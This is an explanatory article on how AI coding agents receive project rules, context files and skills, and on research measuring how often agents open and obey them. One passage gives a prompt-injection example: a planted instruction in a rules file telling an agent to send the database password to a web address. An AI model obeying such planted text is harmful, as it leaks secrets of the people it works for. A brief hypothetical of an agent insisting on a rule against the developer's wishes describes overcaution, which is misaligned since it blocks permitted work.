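# Whether AI agents follow instructions they find in their context, and how indexes of rules change which ones they read

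## How text reaches an AI agent and becomes an instruction

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a file reader or a command shell and acting on the results. Coding agents do this to write and repair software. A person gives the agent its task in a request, but much of what the agent reads while working comes from project files, web pages and command output. Some of this text contains instructions. A team may have written rules for any agent that opens the project, or a stranger may have planted a sentence in a web page, hoping an agent will act on it. Whether agents follow the instructions they find depends first on how the text reaches the model.

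Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a column name in migration 42. Migrations are short scripts that change the structure of a database, and they run in order, once on each copy of the database. The project's top folder contains a file called AGENTS.md, which includes the line "for migrations read .ai/rules/database.md". The only rule in that second file is that migrations are append-only, so a correction goes into a new script and nobody edits an old one. An edit to migration 42 would have no effect on a database where the script has already run. The request suggests editing migration 42, which the rule forbids, but the agent starts work having seen only the line in AGENTS.md and not the rule itself.

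### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into more text and cannot open a file. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a model plus a harness, the program around the model that assembles what it reads, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. For Claude Code they had only a snapshot from March 2026, so some details may have changed since.

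*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, tool descriptions and the developer's request. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and the model generates new tokens from them. These form either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message and no further call, and one request can lead to hundreds of calls before then. In the migration case, the model might first request a command that prints migration 42. After the harness appends the script's text, the model might request a command that prints `.ai/rules/database.md`, or go straight to the edit.

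The context, meaning all the text the model receives at one step, therefore grows at the end. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one, so OpenAI's servers can reuse the computation they have already done on it. To preserve this, Codex adds a new message when a setting changes in mid-conversation and leaves the earlier one alone. A rule that the agent opens late therefore comes after the request and whatever else the agent has read. When the context nears the model's limit, most harnesses replace the history with a summary, and a rule that the model read earlier may survive only as a sentence in it. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code then restores up to five files and cuts each skill (a packaged procedure) to 25,000 tokens.

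Codex builds its first prompt in a fixed order, starting with a system message, the tool definitions and the base instructions for the particular model. Next come a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions the developer has put in a settings file, the "user instructions" that Codex gathers from AGENTS.md and elsewhere, and a note on the working directory. The user's request comes last. Each message has a role, and the roles take priority in the order system, developer, user, assistant. The text of AGENTS.md has the user role, the same as the request.

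The model, though, receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare skills with database queries. A parameterised SQL query sends the command and the values through separate channels, so a value can never become part of the command. They argue that skills have no such separation, so a harness has no basis for refusing to treat retrieved text as a directive. The argument applies only partly to the rest of the context, because roles and message types mark where text came from. But those marks are also just input, and how much weight they have depends on the model's training. Nothing in the loop stops the model from acting on a sentence in a tool result as if the developer had typed it.

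### Four routes into the context

The harness can load a rule before the agent does anything. It loads the pointer in AGENTS.md this way, and the team could have had it load the rule itself too. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, if the team writes `@.ai/rules/database.md` in CLAUDE.md, that harness's own context file, Claude Code copies the whole file into the context at the start, along with any files it imports in turn, to a depth of four. Without the @ sign, the path is only a mention, and Claude Code does not import the file. OpenCode, according to its documentation, does not automatically parse file references in AGENTS.md. The documentation recommends listing the files in a configuration setting instead, which also accepts file patterns and, according to a newer version, web addresses. A rule that Claude Code loads through an import can therefore become only a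 mention when the team moves the project to OpenCode, even if the text stays the same.

A rule can also enter the context when the agent touches a file. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains how to attach a list of path patterns to a rule, so that a rule for `src/api/**` stays out of the context until Claude Code reads something in that folder. The guide gives "Migrations are append-only" as an example of a rule to scope this way. An agent that reads migration 42 then receives the rule without having to look for it. However, the rule cannot arrive before the agent first touches a matching file, and by then the model may have planned its edit. The harness also has to detect that the agent has accessed the file. Claude Code's path-triggered skills respond to its own Read, Edit and Write tools, according to Barbaste and colleagues, so an agent that prints a migration with a shell command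 may well not activate the trigger.

The harness can also let the model choose whether to read a rule. It shows a name and a short description, and the full text enters the context only if the model loads it. Skills work like this. The pointer in the migration example is a handwritten version that gives a path instead of a name and a kind of work as the description. The OpenCode documentation supplies a passage for AGENTS.md that sets up a similar arrangement. It opens with "CRITICAL" and tells the agent to load referenced files "on a need-to-know basis" and never all in advance.

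Finally, the agent can find the rule through its own search. It lists a folder, or searches for the word "migration", and `database.md` turns up. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses searches code by meaning, with vector embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar passages close together). The harnesses rely instead on text search, file-name patterns and syntax parsing. Whether the agent finds a rule file therefore depends a good deal on its wording. If `database.md` uses only the phrase "schema changes", a search of the files' text for "migration" will miss it.

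The harness delivers the text in the first two of these four routes, but the other two depend on the model taking some action, which it may not do.

### The same project in three harnesses

Several harnesses have their own name for the context file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and GEMINI.md for Google's Gemini CLI. The name AGENTS.md has spread across vendors. Codex, OpenCode, Mistral Vibe, Hermes, Pi and OpenHands all read it, and OpenCode also accepts CLAUDE.md. Harnesses that read a file with the same name can still handle it differently.

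OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how Codex loads instruction files. Once per run, at the start, Codex takes one file from the user's home configuration. It then goes from the project's root folder down to the folder where the developer started it, takes at most one file from each folder, and joins them all in that order. It does not look in folders below the starting folder. OpenCode also looks for a context file at the start, searching upwards from the current folder. When the agent's read tool opens a file in a subfolder, OpenCode also attaches the AGENTS.md that governs that subfolder.

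| | Codex | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded at the start | AGENTS.md from the home configuration, then one per folder from the project root down to the starting folder | The first of AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md on the way up, plus files listed in the configuration | CLAUDE.md files for the organisation, the user and the project, with their imports |
| Added when the agent touches a file | No further AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md from the subfolder concerned | Rules and skills whose path patterns match |
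| Skills | Name and description first; full text when the user names the skill or Codex detects a use for it | Name and description first; full text through a skill tool | Full text through a skill tool, or when a path matches |

Suppose the team drops the pointer and puts its rule in `db/migrations/AGENTS.md`, beside the scripts. The developer starts the agent in the project's root folder, as most people would. OpenCode adds the rule to the context when the read tool opens migration 42. Codex doesn't, so its agent sees the rule only if it finds the file itself. The two agents may then behave differently because only one received the rule, and an observer who saw only the outcome could mistake this for a difference in how well the models follow rules.

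OpenAI writes that in Codex, files closer to the working folder override earlier ones "because they appear later in the combined prompt". This override is weak. If the root file permits edits to old migrations and a deeper file prohibits them, the model receives both rules, and the override works only if the model follows the later one. A file named AGENTS.override.md is stronger within its own folder, because Codex reads it and skips the AGENTS.md next to it. Codex also stops adding files once their combined length reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default. Since it starts at the root, it leaves out the deepest files, which tend to hold the most specific rules.

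### Progressive disclosure

Li and colleagues report that Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025, published the specification as an open standard that December, and later handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. They say several dozen products have adopted the format. Nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support it. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which opens with a short header and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The header must contain a name and a description. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and other documents.

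The design is based on progressive disclosure, in which the agent sees short descriptions first and the full text only when it requests it. Li and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. Let the installed skills be $s_1, \ldots, s_n$.

1. At startup the harness places the pair $m_i = (name_i, desc_i)$ for every skill $s_i$ in the system prompt. This is the metadata, and the agent has it from the beginning.
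2. When a request $q$ comes in, the agent arrives at a value $r(q, m_i)$ for each skill, 1 if the skill is relevant and 0 if it is not. Where the value is 1, the agent reads the body of that SKILL.md into its context.
3. If the body refers to supplementary files, the agent opens the ones it needs. If the body calls for a bundled script, the agent runs it, and only the script's output enters the context. The model never sees the code.

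If the team turned its rule into a skill, the first level might be the name "database-migrations" and the description "Use when creating or changing a migration". The append-only rule would go in the body. The agent would rarely need a guide to undoing a failed migration, so the guide could go in a separate file that the agent would open only when needed.

Holding back the full text of skills until it is needed saves room in the agent's context. A harness with a hundred skills loads a hundred names and descriptions at startup, and the full text of perhaps one or two. Hermes, a harness from Nous Research, comes with 72 skills, which is a clear reason not to load them all in full. Eight of the nine adopters in the source-code study now hold back the full text; only OpenClaw, a personal assistant that reaches its user through messaging services, still loads everything at once.

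This saving creates a risk at the second level. The language model determines $r(q, m_i)$ by reading the description and making a judgement, not by running a program. If it wrongly settles on 0, the rule never enters the context, and there is no other sign of the error. The trigger rate, which is how often agents open a skill that applies, has to be measured by experiment.

On this account, a pointer in AGENTS.md is a home-made skill. The line containing the pointer is the first level, `database.md` is the second, and any file that `database.md` mentions is the third. Pointers and skills work in nearly the same way in Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, because Pi has no special tool for skills. It lists their descriptions in the prompt, and the agent opens the files with its ordinary file-reading tool.

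### Opening, obeying and being right to obey

Suppose the developer comes back to find a new migration, number 43, and migration 42 untouched. The agent may have complied with the rule without ever opening `database.md`, since append-only migrations are common practice and the model could have learned the habit in training. The developer can only tell whether the agent opened the file by checking the record of tool calls.

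Suppose the agent edits migration 42 despite the rule against it. If it never opened the rule file, a clearer pointer or a path trigger might help. If it had the rule in its context and edited the script anyway, a better pointer won't help, because the problem is compliance, meaning how far the agent follows a rule that is in its context. The finished code looks the same in both cases, so the code alone doesn't show which fix is needed.

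Loading a rule does not enforce it. Anthropic states in its documentation that Claude treats CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration", and it advises anyone who needs to block an action outright to use a hook, a check that the harness runs before it carries out a tool call. A hook could reject every edit to an existing migration, regardless of what the model had read or how it had interpreted it. Text in the prompt cannot do this. Barbaste and colleagues call such text "a behavioral wish, not a mechanism", and give an example from OpenCode. The description of its edit tool warns that the tool will return an error if the agent has not read the file first, but they searched the tool's source and found no code that does this.

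Whether the agent should follow an instruction is a separate question from whether it does. If the developer knows that migration 42 has never run anywhere and wants it edited in place, an agent that insists on the rule gets in the way. If someone outside the team has put an instruction in `database.md` to send the database password to a web address, that is prompt injection, and an agent that complies does harm.

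Harness makers disagree about how much authority to give the text an agent finds. Codex gives AGENTS.md the same role as the user's request. OpenHands wraps text from the repository in markers that label it untrusted. According to Li and colleagues, the skills specification places an activated skill at operator level, alongside the system prompt. The system prompt of Mistral Vibe, Mistral's harness, ranks skills sixth out of seven. Barbaste and colleagues report the order, from highest to lowest, as critical instructions, the user, the repository's AGENTS.md, the user's own AGENTS.md, the prompt's defaults, skills and connected tools, and external data, which the model is to treat purely as data. The ranking doesn't cover `.ai/rules/database.md`. The repository's AGENTS.md, which ranks third, sends the agent to that file, but the text comes back as tool output, and the ranking doesn't specify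 whether a file has the same rank as the line that pointed to it.

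## Whether agents follow the instruction files loaded for them

When a harness loads AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the start, the agent doesn't have to open the file, only follow it. Agents do run the tools and tests that these files recommend, and in one experiment they added a comment that no agent wrote without the file. But they also skip simple rules in a large share of cases, and following the rules has not made them measurably better at finishing their tasks.

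### Four agents with and without a context file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents repair and extend real software. The researchers, most of them at ETH Zurich, ran four pairings of harness and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, is an established benchmark of 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects. In each task, the agent receives the project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it succeeds if the code it writes passes a set of tests. The developers of those projects had not written context files, so the group built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 smaller Python projects whose developers had written them. These tasks came from pull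 requests, which are code changes proposed to a project's maintainers. Many of the pull requests lacked tests or a usable description, so the group had an agent write both and then reviewed the results by hand. In 25 of the tasks, they removed tests for requirements that weren't in the description.

Each agent attempted each task once with no context file and once with a file that a model had generated through the harness's own setup command. For the 138 newer tasks only, each agent also made one attempt with the file that the project's developers had written.

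The context files changed which tools the agents used. Agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05.

Obedience may not explain all of that gap, because the comparison is between different repositories. A team that mentions uv in its context file probably runs its project with uv, and an agent could learn this from the README or the project's configuration. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a safer comparison, between runs on the same task with and without the file. With the file, the agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used uv and repository-specific tools more. So the files do influence tool use, though probably by less than the ratio of 1.6 to 0.01 suggests.

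The agents did not solve significantly more tasks. These are the success rates and average costs per task on the 138 newer tasks:

| Harness and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
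| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

Averaged over the four agents, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about 2 points. On SWE-bench Lite, the generated files lowered it by half a point. All three changes could be due to chance, but the difference of about 4 points between the developers' files and the generated ones is statistically significant (p = 0.038). Costs rose more clearly. The generated files added 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the newer tasks. The developers' files added about 19% on average, with by far the largest increase for GPT-5.2.

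A result of "no significant change" does not rule out a modest benefit. With 138 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error on every success rate in the table is about 4 points, so the experiment could easily miss a true gain of 2 or 3 points.

### Obeying a rule without benefiting by it

It may seem odd that agents follow a file's instructions and do no better for it. Let $c$ be the increase that the file produces in the share of runs where the agent does what a rule asks. Let $s_1$ be the chance of solving the task when the agent does so, and $s_0$ the chance when it does not. If the rule affects success only through that behaviour, the change in the success rate is

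$$\Delta S = c\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are equal, success does not change even when the agent obeys every time, but the behaviour still uses resources in every run. For example, running the full test suite uses tokens each time, but it changes the outcome only when the suite exposes an error that the agent then repairs.

In a test close to this example, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the passages about testing from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. On the 138 newer tasks, the average cost fell from $0.47 to $0.37 and the success rate fell from 68.1% to 66.7%. On SWE-bench Lite, the average cost fell from $0.33 to $0.28 and the success rate rose from 54.4% to 57.7%. Both cost reductions were statistically significant, but neither change in success rate was.

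The files increased reasoning as well as testing. On the newer tasks, GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens (text the model generates while working out what to do) with the developers' files than without them, while GPT-5.1 mini used 2% more. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the additional instructions make the task harder.

Many context files also contain an overview of the project's folders, which is information rather than a rule. To test whether the overview helped, the group counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the original developers had changed in their fix. The context files did not meaningfully shorten this search for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with them, partly because it searched for the context files and read them again even though their text was already in its context.

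The overviews may repeat what an agent can find elsewhere. When the group deleted all other documentation from the repositories, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average for the three agents tested (they left out Claude Code because of the expense). This fits the group's advice to limit context files to requirements that an agent cannot learn from the README or the code.

A benchmark's tests might also miss the benefit of obeying a rule. Suppose a benchmark turned the column-name correction in migration 42 into a task. Its tests would probably create an empty database, run all the migrations in order and check the column's name. An agent that edited migration 42 would pass, and so would one that obeyed the append-only rule and added migration 43. The edit only fails on a database where migration 42 has already run, and the tests would never use one. Obeying the rule would therefore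 not improve the agent's score, even though the rule protects the team's real database. The success rates in the ETH Zurich experiment have the same limit. They measure whether code passes tests, so a context file written to enforce a team's conventions could do exactly that without raising the success rate.

### Why another experiment found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reported an apparently opposite result on efficiency. They ran Codex with gpt-5.2-codex on 124 tasks from 10 repositories, once with and once without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median run time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70. Median output tokens fell 17%, and the mean fell 20%.

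Gloaguen and colleagues calculated the dollar price of all the model's work, while Lulla and colleagues counted seconds and tokens. Most of the tokens in a coding run are input, because the harness sends the growing context back to the model at every step. In the runs without AGENTS.md, output averaged less than 2% of input. The median token total was 1% higher with the file and the mean was 10% lower, but neither difference was significant. Providers charge different rates for input, cached input and output, so we can't tell from these totals which runs were cheaper.

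The tasks differed too. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests that changed at most 100 lines in at most five files, whereas the pull requests behind the 138 ETH Zurich tasks changed 119 lines on average and as many as 1,973. Lulla and colleagues also selected AGENTS.md files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that such files could spare an agent some exploration on a small task, but they did not analyse the agents' steps to check this.

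They also did not test whether the code worked. They inspected 50 tasks to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. This rules out empty answers but would not reveal an agent that finished sooner because it checked its work less. Without success rates, the shorter runs are evidence that agents finished faster, but not that working solutions were cheaper to produce.

These differences don't fully resolve the disagreement. Reasoning is a form of output, and with a context file, GPT-5.2 reasoned more in one experiment while gpt-5.2-codex produced less output in the other. The models are related but not the same, and no one has yet run both on the same tasks. Other controlled experiments lean towards the ETH Zurich result. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026), a survey of the literature, found that controlled studies other than Lulla's reported higher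 costs and little or no gain in success.

### How often an agent keeps a simple rule

Counts of tool use show that a file has influence, but they don't give a compliance rate. An agent that runs uv 1.6 times per task may still have used another package manager where the file required uv. To calculate a compliance rate, a researcher needs a rule that applies at known points and a trace at each point showing whether the agent followed it.

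McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether Claude Code would follow a rule in a project's CLAUDE.md to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal code audit. A program checked each function for the comment. In runs without the file, the agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so any comment in the other runs came from the instruction. The experiment ran 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

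In the reference setup, with the rule at the top of a 250-line file, Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to only 67.7% of functions, even though the comment was trivial and unambiguous and the harness had loaded the rule before the work began. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, added it to 54.9% with the same file and the same version of Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it needed a newer version of the harness that turned on adaptive thinking by default, so the improvement could come from the model or the harness. Opus 4.7 also replied with a question and wrote no code in 38 of its 150 runs.

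McMillan then changed the structure of the instruction files. Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60.0% of cases with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect of length by about ten to one. The rule's position made no detectable difference, and neither did adding AGENTS.md and further CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, but for these two changes the experiment can only rule out effects larger than about 6 percentage points.

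The task mattered far more. Sonnet 4.6 complied in 84.4% of cases when it built a button and in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that consisted mainly of changing old code. McMillan declines to conclude from this one task that agents follow rules less often when they edit, which seems right, since the tasks differed in many other ways.

### Many rules at once

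McMillan checked agents' compliance with only one rule, but a real context file contains many, and the number a model can follow at once has changed quickly. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of the 20 models tested included only 68% of the words when given all 500. According to Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a threshold and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost accuracy early. Most errors were omissions.

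Those figures are now out of date. In 2026 Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, ran the test again with newer models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that the newer models included every word from a list of 500, so the company extended the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. At 5,000, Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of the words and GPT-5.5 included 99%, though GPT-5.5 had dipped at 4,000. The post concludes that long skill files are now viable, but notes that including words is only a proxy for following instructions in general.

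It may be a poor proxy. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint, asked models for a short essay under between 10 and 160 rules. Five of them fixed the length, the first word, the closing sentence, the number of paragraphs and the absence of exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. A program checked the essays, and Eliav counted the share that obeyed every rule:

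| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this fall would happen even if the model followed each rule just as reliably in a longer list. If a model keeps each of $k$ rules with probability $p$, independently of the others, it keeps all of them with probability $p^k$, which is only 45% at $p = 0.99$ and $k = 80$. But on the same assumption, Sonnet 5's results imply that it kept each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40, so it also became less reliable on each rule as the list grew.

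The kind of rule probably explains much of the contrast with Arize's results. A report can grow to fit more required words, but Eliav's essays had a fixed length, so each new required word took up some of the available space. Eliav found the same collapse by the time there were 80 rules when counting only the five structural rules, which suggests that the extra words made them harder to follow.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) also separates obeying each rule from obeying all of them. Across 15 models and up to 12 constraints, the pass rate for individual constraints fell gradually as constraints were added, while the chance of meeting all of them fell steeply. With eight constraints, one model met about 41% of them overall and met all eight in 5.7% of its answers. If the failures were independent, fewer than one answer in a thousand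 would have met all eight, so the failures must cluster, with some answers meeting nearly every constraint and others very few. For the strongest model, the chance of meeting every constraint dropped below half at seven constraints.

These thresholds vary too much for a single limit on the number of rules to be meaningful. According to Kutomanov, they vary because most benchmarks don't separate the number of instructions from how difficult they are and how they affect one another. *Instruction Capacity* therefore uses rules of a single kind, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. By that measure, GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. The paper has no figures for newer models.

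The lower end of these ranges is probably the relevant one for coding agents. The developers' files in the ETH Zurich tasks averaged 641 words, enough for a few dozen rules, many of which would not apply to a given task. McMillan checked only one rule as the text around it grew, which helps to explain why the study found no effect of length. If compliance with each rule drops slightly as more rules are added, the drop will be hard to see when checking a single rule but obvious in the share of work that follows all of them.

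Formatting is unlikely to help much. Eliav found no reliable advantage for Markdown over plain text in any of the five models. The position of the rules in the prompt mattered more in four of them, though the direction varied. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. Harnesses differ in where they put a context file, so the same file could work better in one harness than in another.

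### Rules that conflict

A model sometimes can't follow all of its instructions, even when none of them openly contradicts another. In one case from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and broke four of them by obeying another that asked for output in JSON, a rigid data format. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, the share that GPT-5-mini followed fell from about 96% to 20%. The share fell to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model and 43% for a Gemini model. The paper attributes the decline to interference between instructions, which would also explain why a model can fail at twenty ordinary requirements yet handle five hundred compatible keywords.

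McMillan tested whether an agent follows a rule less often when another instruction file contradicts it. A rule in CLAUDE.md required a `// @tracked` comment inside function bodies, and in some sessions AGENTS.md banned all comments there except documentation. Claude Code loaded both files. Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to 64.1% of functions with the ban and 63.7% without it, and the Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by nearly twenty to one.

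Contradictions may still be harmful in other cases. One rule was a specific requirement with a stated purpose and the other was general advice about tidy code, so a reader could reasonably treat the first as an exception to the second. Two equally specific rules, such as one that permits edits to old migrations and one that forbids them, could produce a different result. McMillan also suggests that a conflict between rules with more similar wording might have an effect.

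Rules can also conflict with the code. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may import which others, taken from context files in open-source projects. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written. An agent in such a project reads a prohibition and then sees examples of the prohibited pattern in the files it opens. Ghimire and Damian did not measure how agents respond. McMillan's projects had a similar mismatch, since none of their existing functions carried the required comment, and compliance was lowest where the agent mainly edited existing code. McMillan's experiment was not designed to test whether the mismatch and the low compliance are connected, but this would be worth testing.

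### Long sessions

Compliance also tends to fall during a session. In McMillan's data, each further function that Sonnet 4.6 wrote lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so a model that complies 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. After ten more functions, its odds would be about 2.2 to 1, or 69% compliance. Compliance also declined for Opus 4.6, and for Sonnet 4.6 on the second project. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication.

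The average combines tasks with very different results. When Sonnet 4.6 built an analytics dashboard, the odds of compliance fell by 17% per function, but when it added a login system there was no overall downward trend. Compliance also varied by type of file. In the dashboard's component files, which hold reusable parts of the interface, compliance was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the fourth to the fifteenth and 14% after that. In page and layout files, it stayed high throughout.

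When the agent breaks the rule, it usually does so early and then still follows it some of the time. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still added the comment to 55% of later functions. McMillan considers two explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The agent may never have properly adopted the rule, or the rule may influence the agent less as it generates more code.

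Longer conversations show a similar decline. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests whether models keep following constraints taken from real conversations over 50 turns. It covers ten open-weight models, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy fell between the first and last turn by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. A turn counts as accurate only if the answer meets every active constraint, so the second figure reflects both the length of the conversation and the number of constraints. A language model judged the answers, which is less reliable than having a program check for a fixed comment.

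None of this shows what happens when a harness replaces the conversation history with a summary. Each of McMillan's sessions started from a single request, and the median session had 14 turns, whereas a developer may keep one session going for hours.

Repeating the rules seems to help. Kutomanov describes a 2024 test, MMMT-IF, in which three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to follow up to six formatting requirements that the user introduced over 20 turns. The share they met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the last. Restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by 22 points on average. The models could evidently meet many of the requirements they had missed, and part of their difficulty was finding them again in the conversation. For coding agents, McMillan recommends hooks that repeat a rule in the context while the agent works,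 and automatic checks of the finished code, but did not test either.

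## Whether agents open files and skills they have only been told about

When a harness loads only a pointer or a skill's description, the agent must choose to open the full text, and agents differ widely in how often they do. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 opened the relevant skill 97% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 32%. DeepSeek's rate doubled in a different harness. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, found that its agent did not invoke an available skill in 56% of test cases.

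### What the Skill-Use benchmark measures

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. The researchers started with 105,586 skills from public GitHub repositories and looked for requirements, such as a particular tool or order of steps, that a strong model would not meet on its own and that leave evidence. For instance, a skill might require request limits per user, where a model would otherwise set them per IP address. The agent receives a request worded like a user's, the files to work on, and the skill's name, short description and path. It sees the procedure only if it opens the skill.

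The benchmark gives each run three scores:

- Trigger, $g$, is 1 if the agent retrieved the skill and 0 if it did not.
- Compliance, $C$, is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed requirements that the agent met.
- Boundary, $B$, is the weighted share of the skill's prohibitions that the agent respected.

The Skill-Use score combines them:

$$SU = g\,[\,0.7\,C + 0.3\,B\,].$$

Suppose the team turned its migration rule into a skill with three requirements: write a new script (weight 1), create it with the project's generator (0.5) and try it on a copy of the database (0.5). The skill also has two prohibitions of equal weight, against editing old scripts and against connecting to the live database. An agent opens the skill, creates migration 43 with the generator and respects both prohibitions, but doesn't try the script on a copy of the database. Then $C = 1.5/2 = 0.75$ and $B = 1$,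 so $SU = 0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.825$. An agent that did the same work without opening the skill would score 0.

Trigger is the most dependable of these measurements because a program reads it from the record of tool calls. GPT-5.4 judged the rubric items that a program could not check. When Han and colleagues had the same judge score 83 runs three times, a single run's SU typically varied by about 0.14. Averages over 177 tasks vary much less, but small gaps between models still mean little.

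### Opening rates in Claude Code and Codex

| Model | Claude Code: opened | Compliance once open | SU | Codex: opened | Compliance once open | SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 0.625 | 0.613 | 96.6% | 0.490 | 0.504 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 0.606 | 0.590 | 83.6% | 0.626 | 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 0.638 | 0.597 | 88.1% | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 0.592 | 0.501 | 86.4% | 0.497 | 0.446 |
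| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 0.590 | 0.262 | 68.4% | 0.304 | 0.238 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7% | 0.576 | 0.190 | 70.6% | 0.529 | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 0.588 | 0.195 | 65.0% | 0.571 | 0.379 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 0.638 | 0.202 | 70.6% | 0.599 | 0.421 |

In Claude Code, four models opened the skill in at least 83% of runs and the other four in fewer than half. Once they opened it, all eight followed it about equally well. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the best compliance in the table, at 0.638, so GLM-5.1's low SU comes almost entirely from skills it didn't open. The best models open nearly every skill but still miss more than a third of the skill's requirements, by weight.

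Han and colleagues also report higher SU values for DeepSeek (0.250), GLM (0.267) and Qwen (0.318) in Claude Code, but these don't match their formula. DeepSeek opened the skill in 32.4% of runs and averaged 0.621 when it did, so the formula gives about 0.20 rather than 0.250.

Agents can meet some of a skill's requirements without opening it. DeepSeek's compliance was 0.439 over all its runs and 0.588 over the runs in which it opened the skill. These averages imply compliance of about 0.37 in the remaining runs, and the same calculation gives 0.37 for GLM and 0.38 for Kimi. So these models met over a third of the requirements without having read them, even though the benchmark was meant to exclude every requirement that a model would meet by habit. Opening the skill seems to have raised compliance by a little over 0.2, though models may also be more likely to open skills on tasks where the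 procedure is easier to follow.

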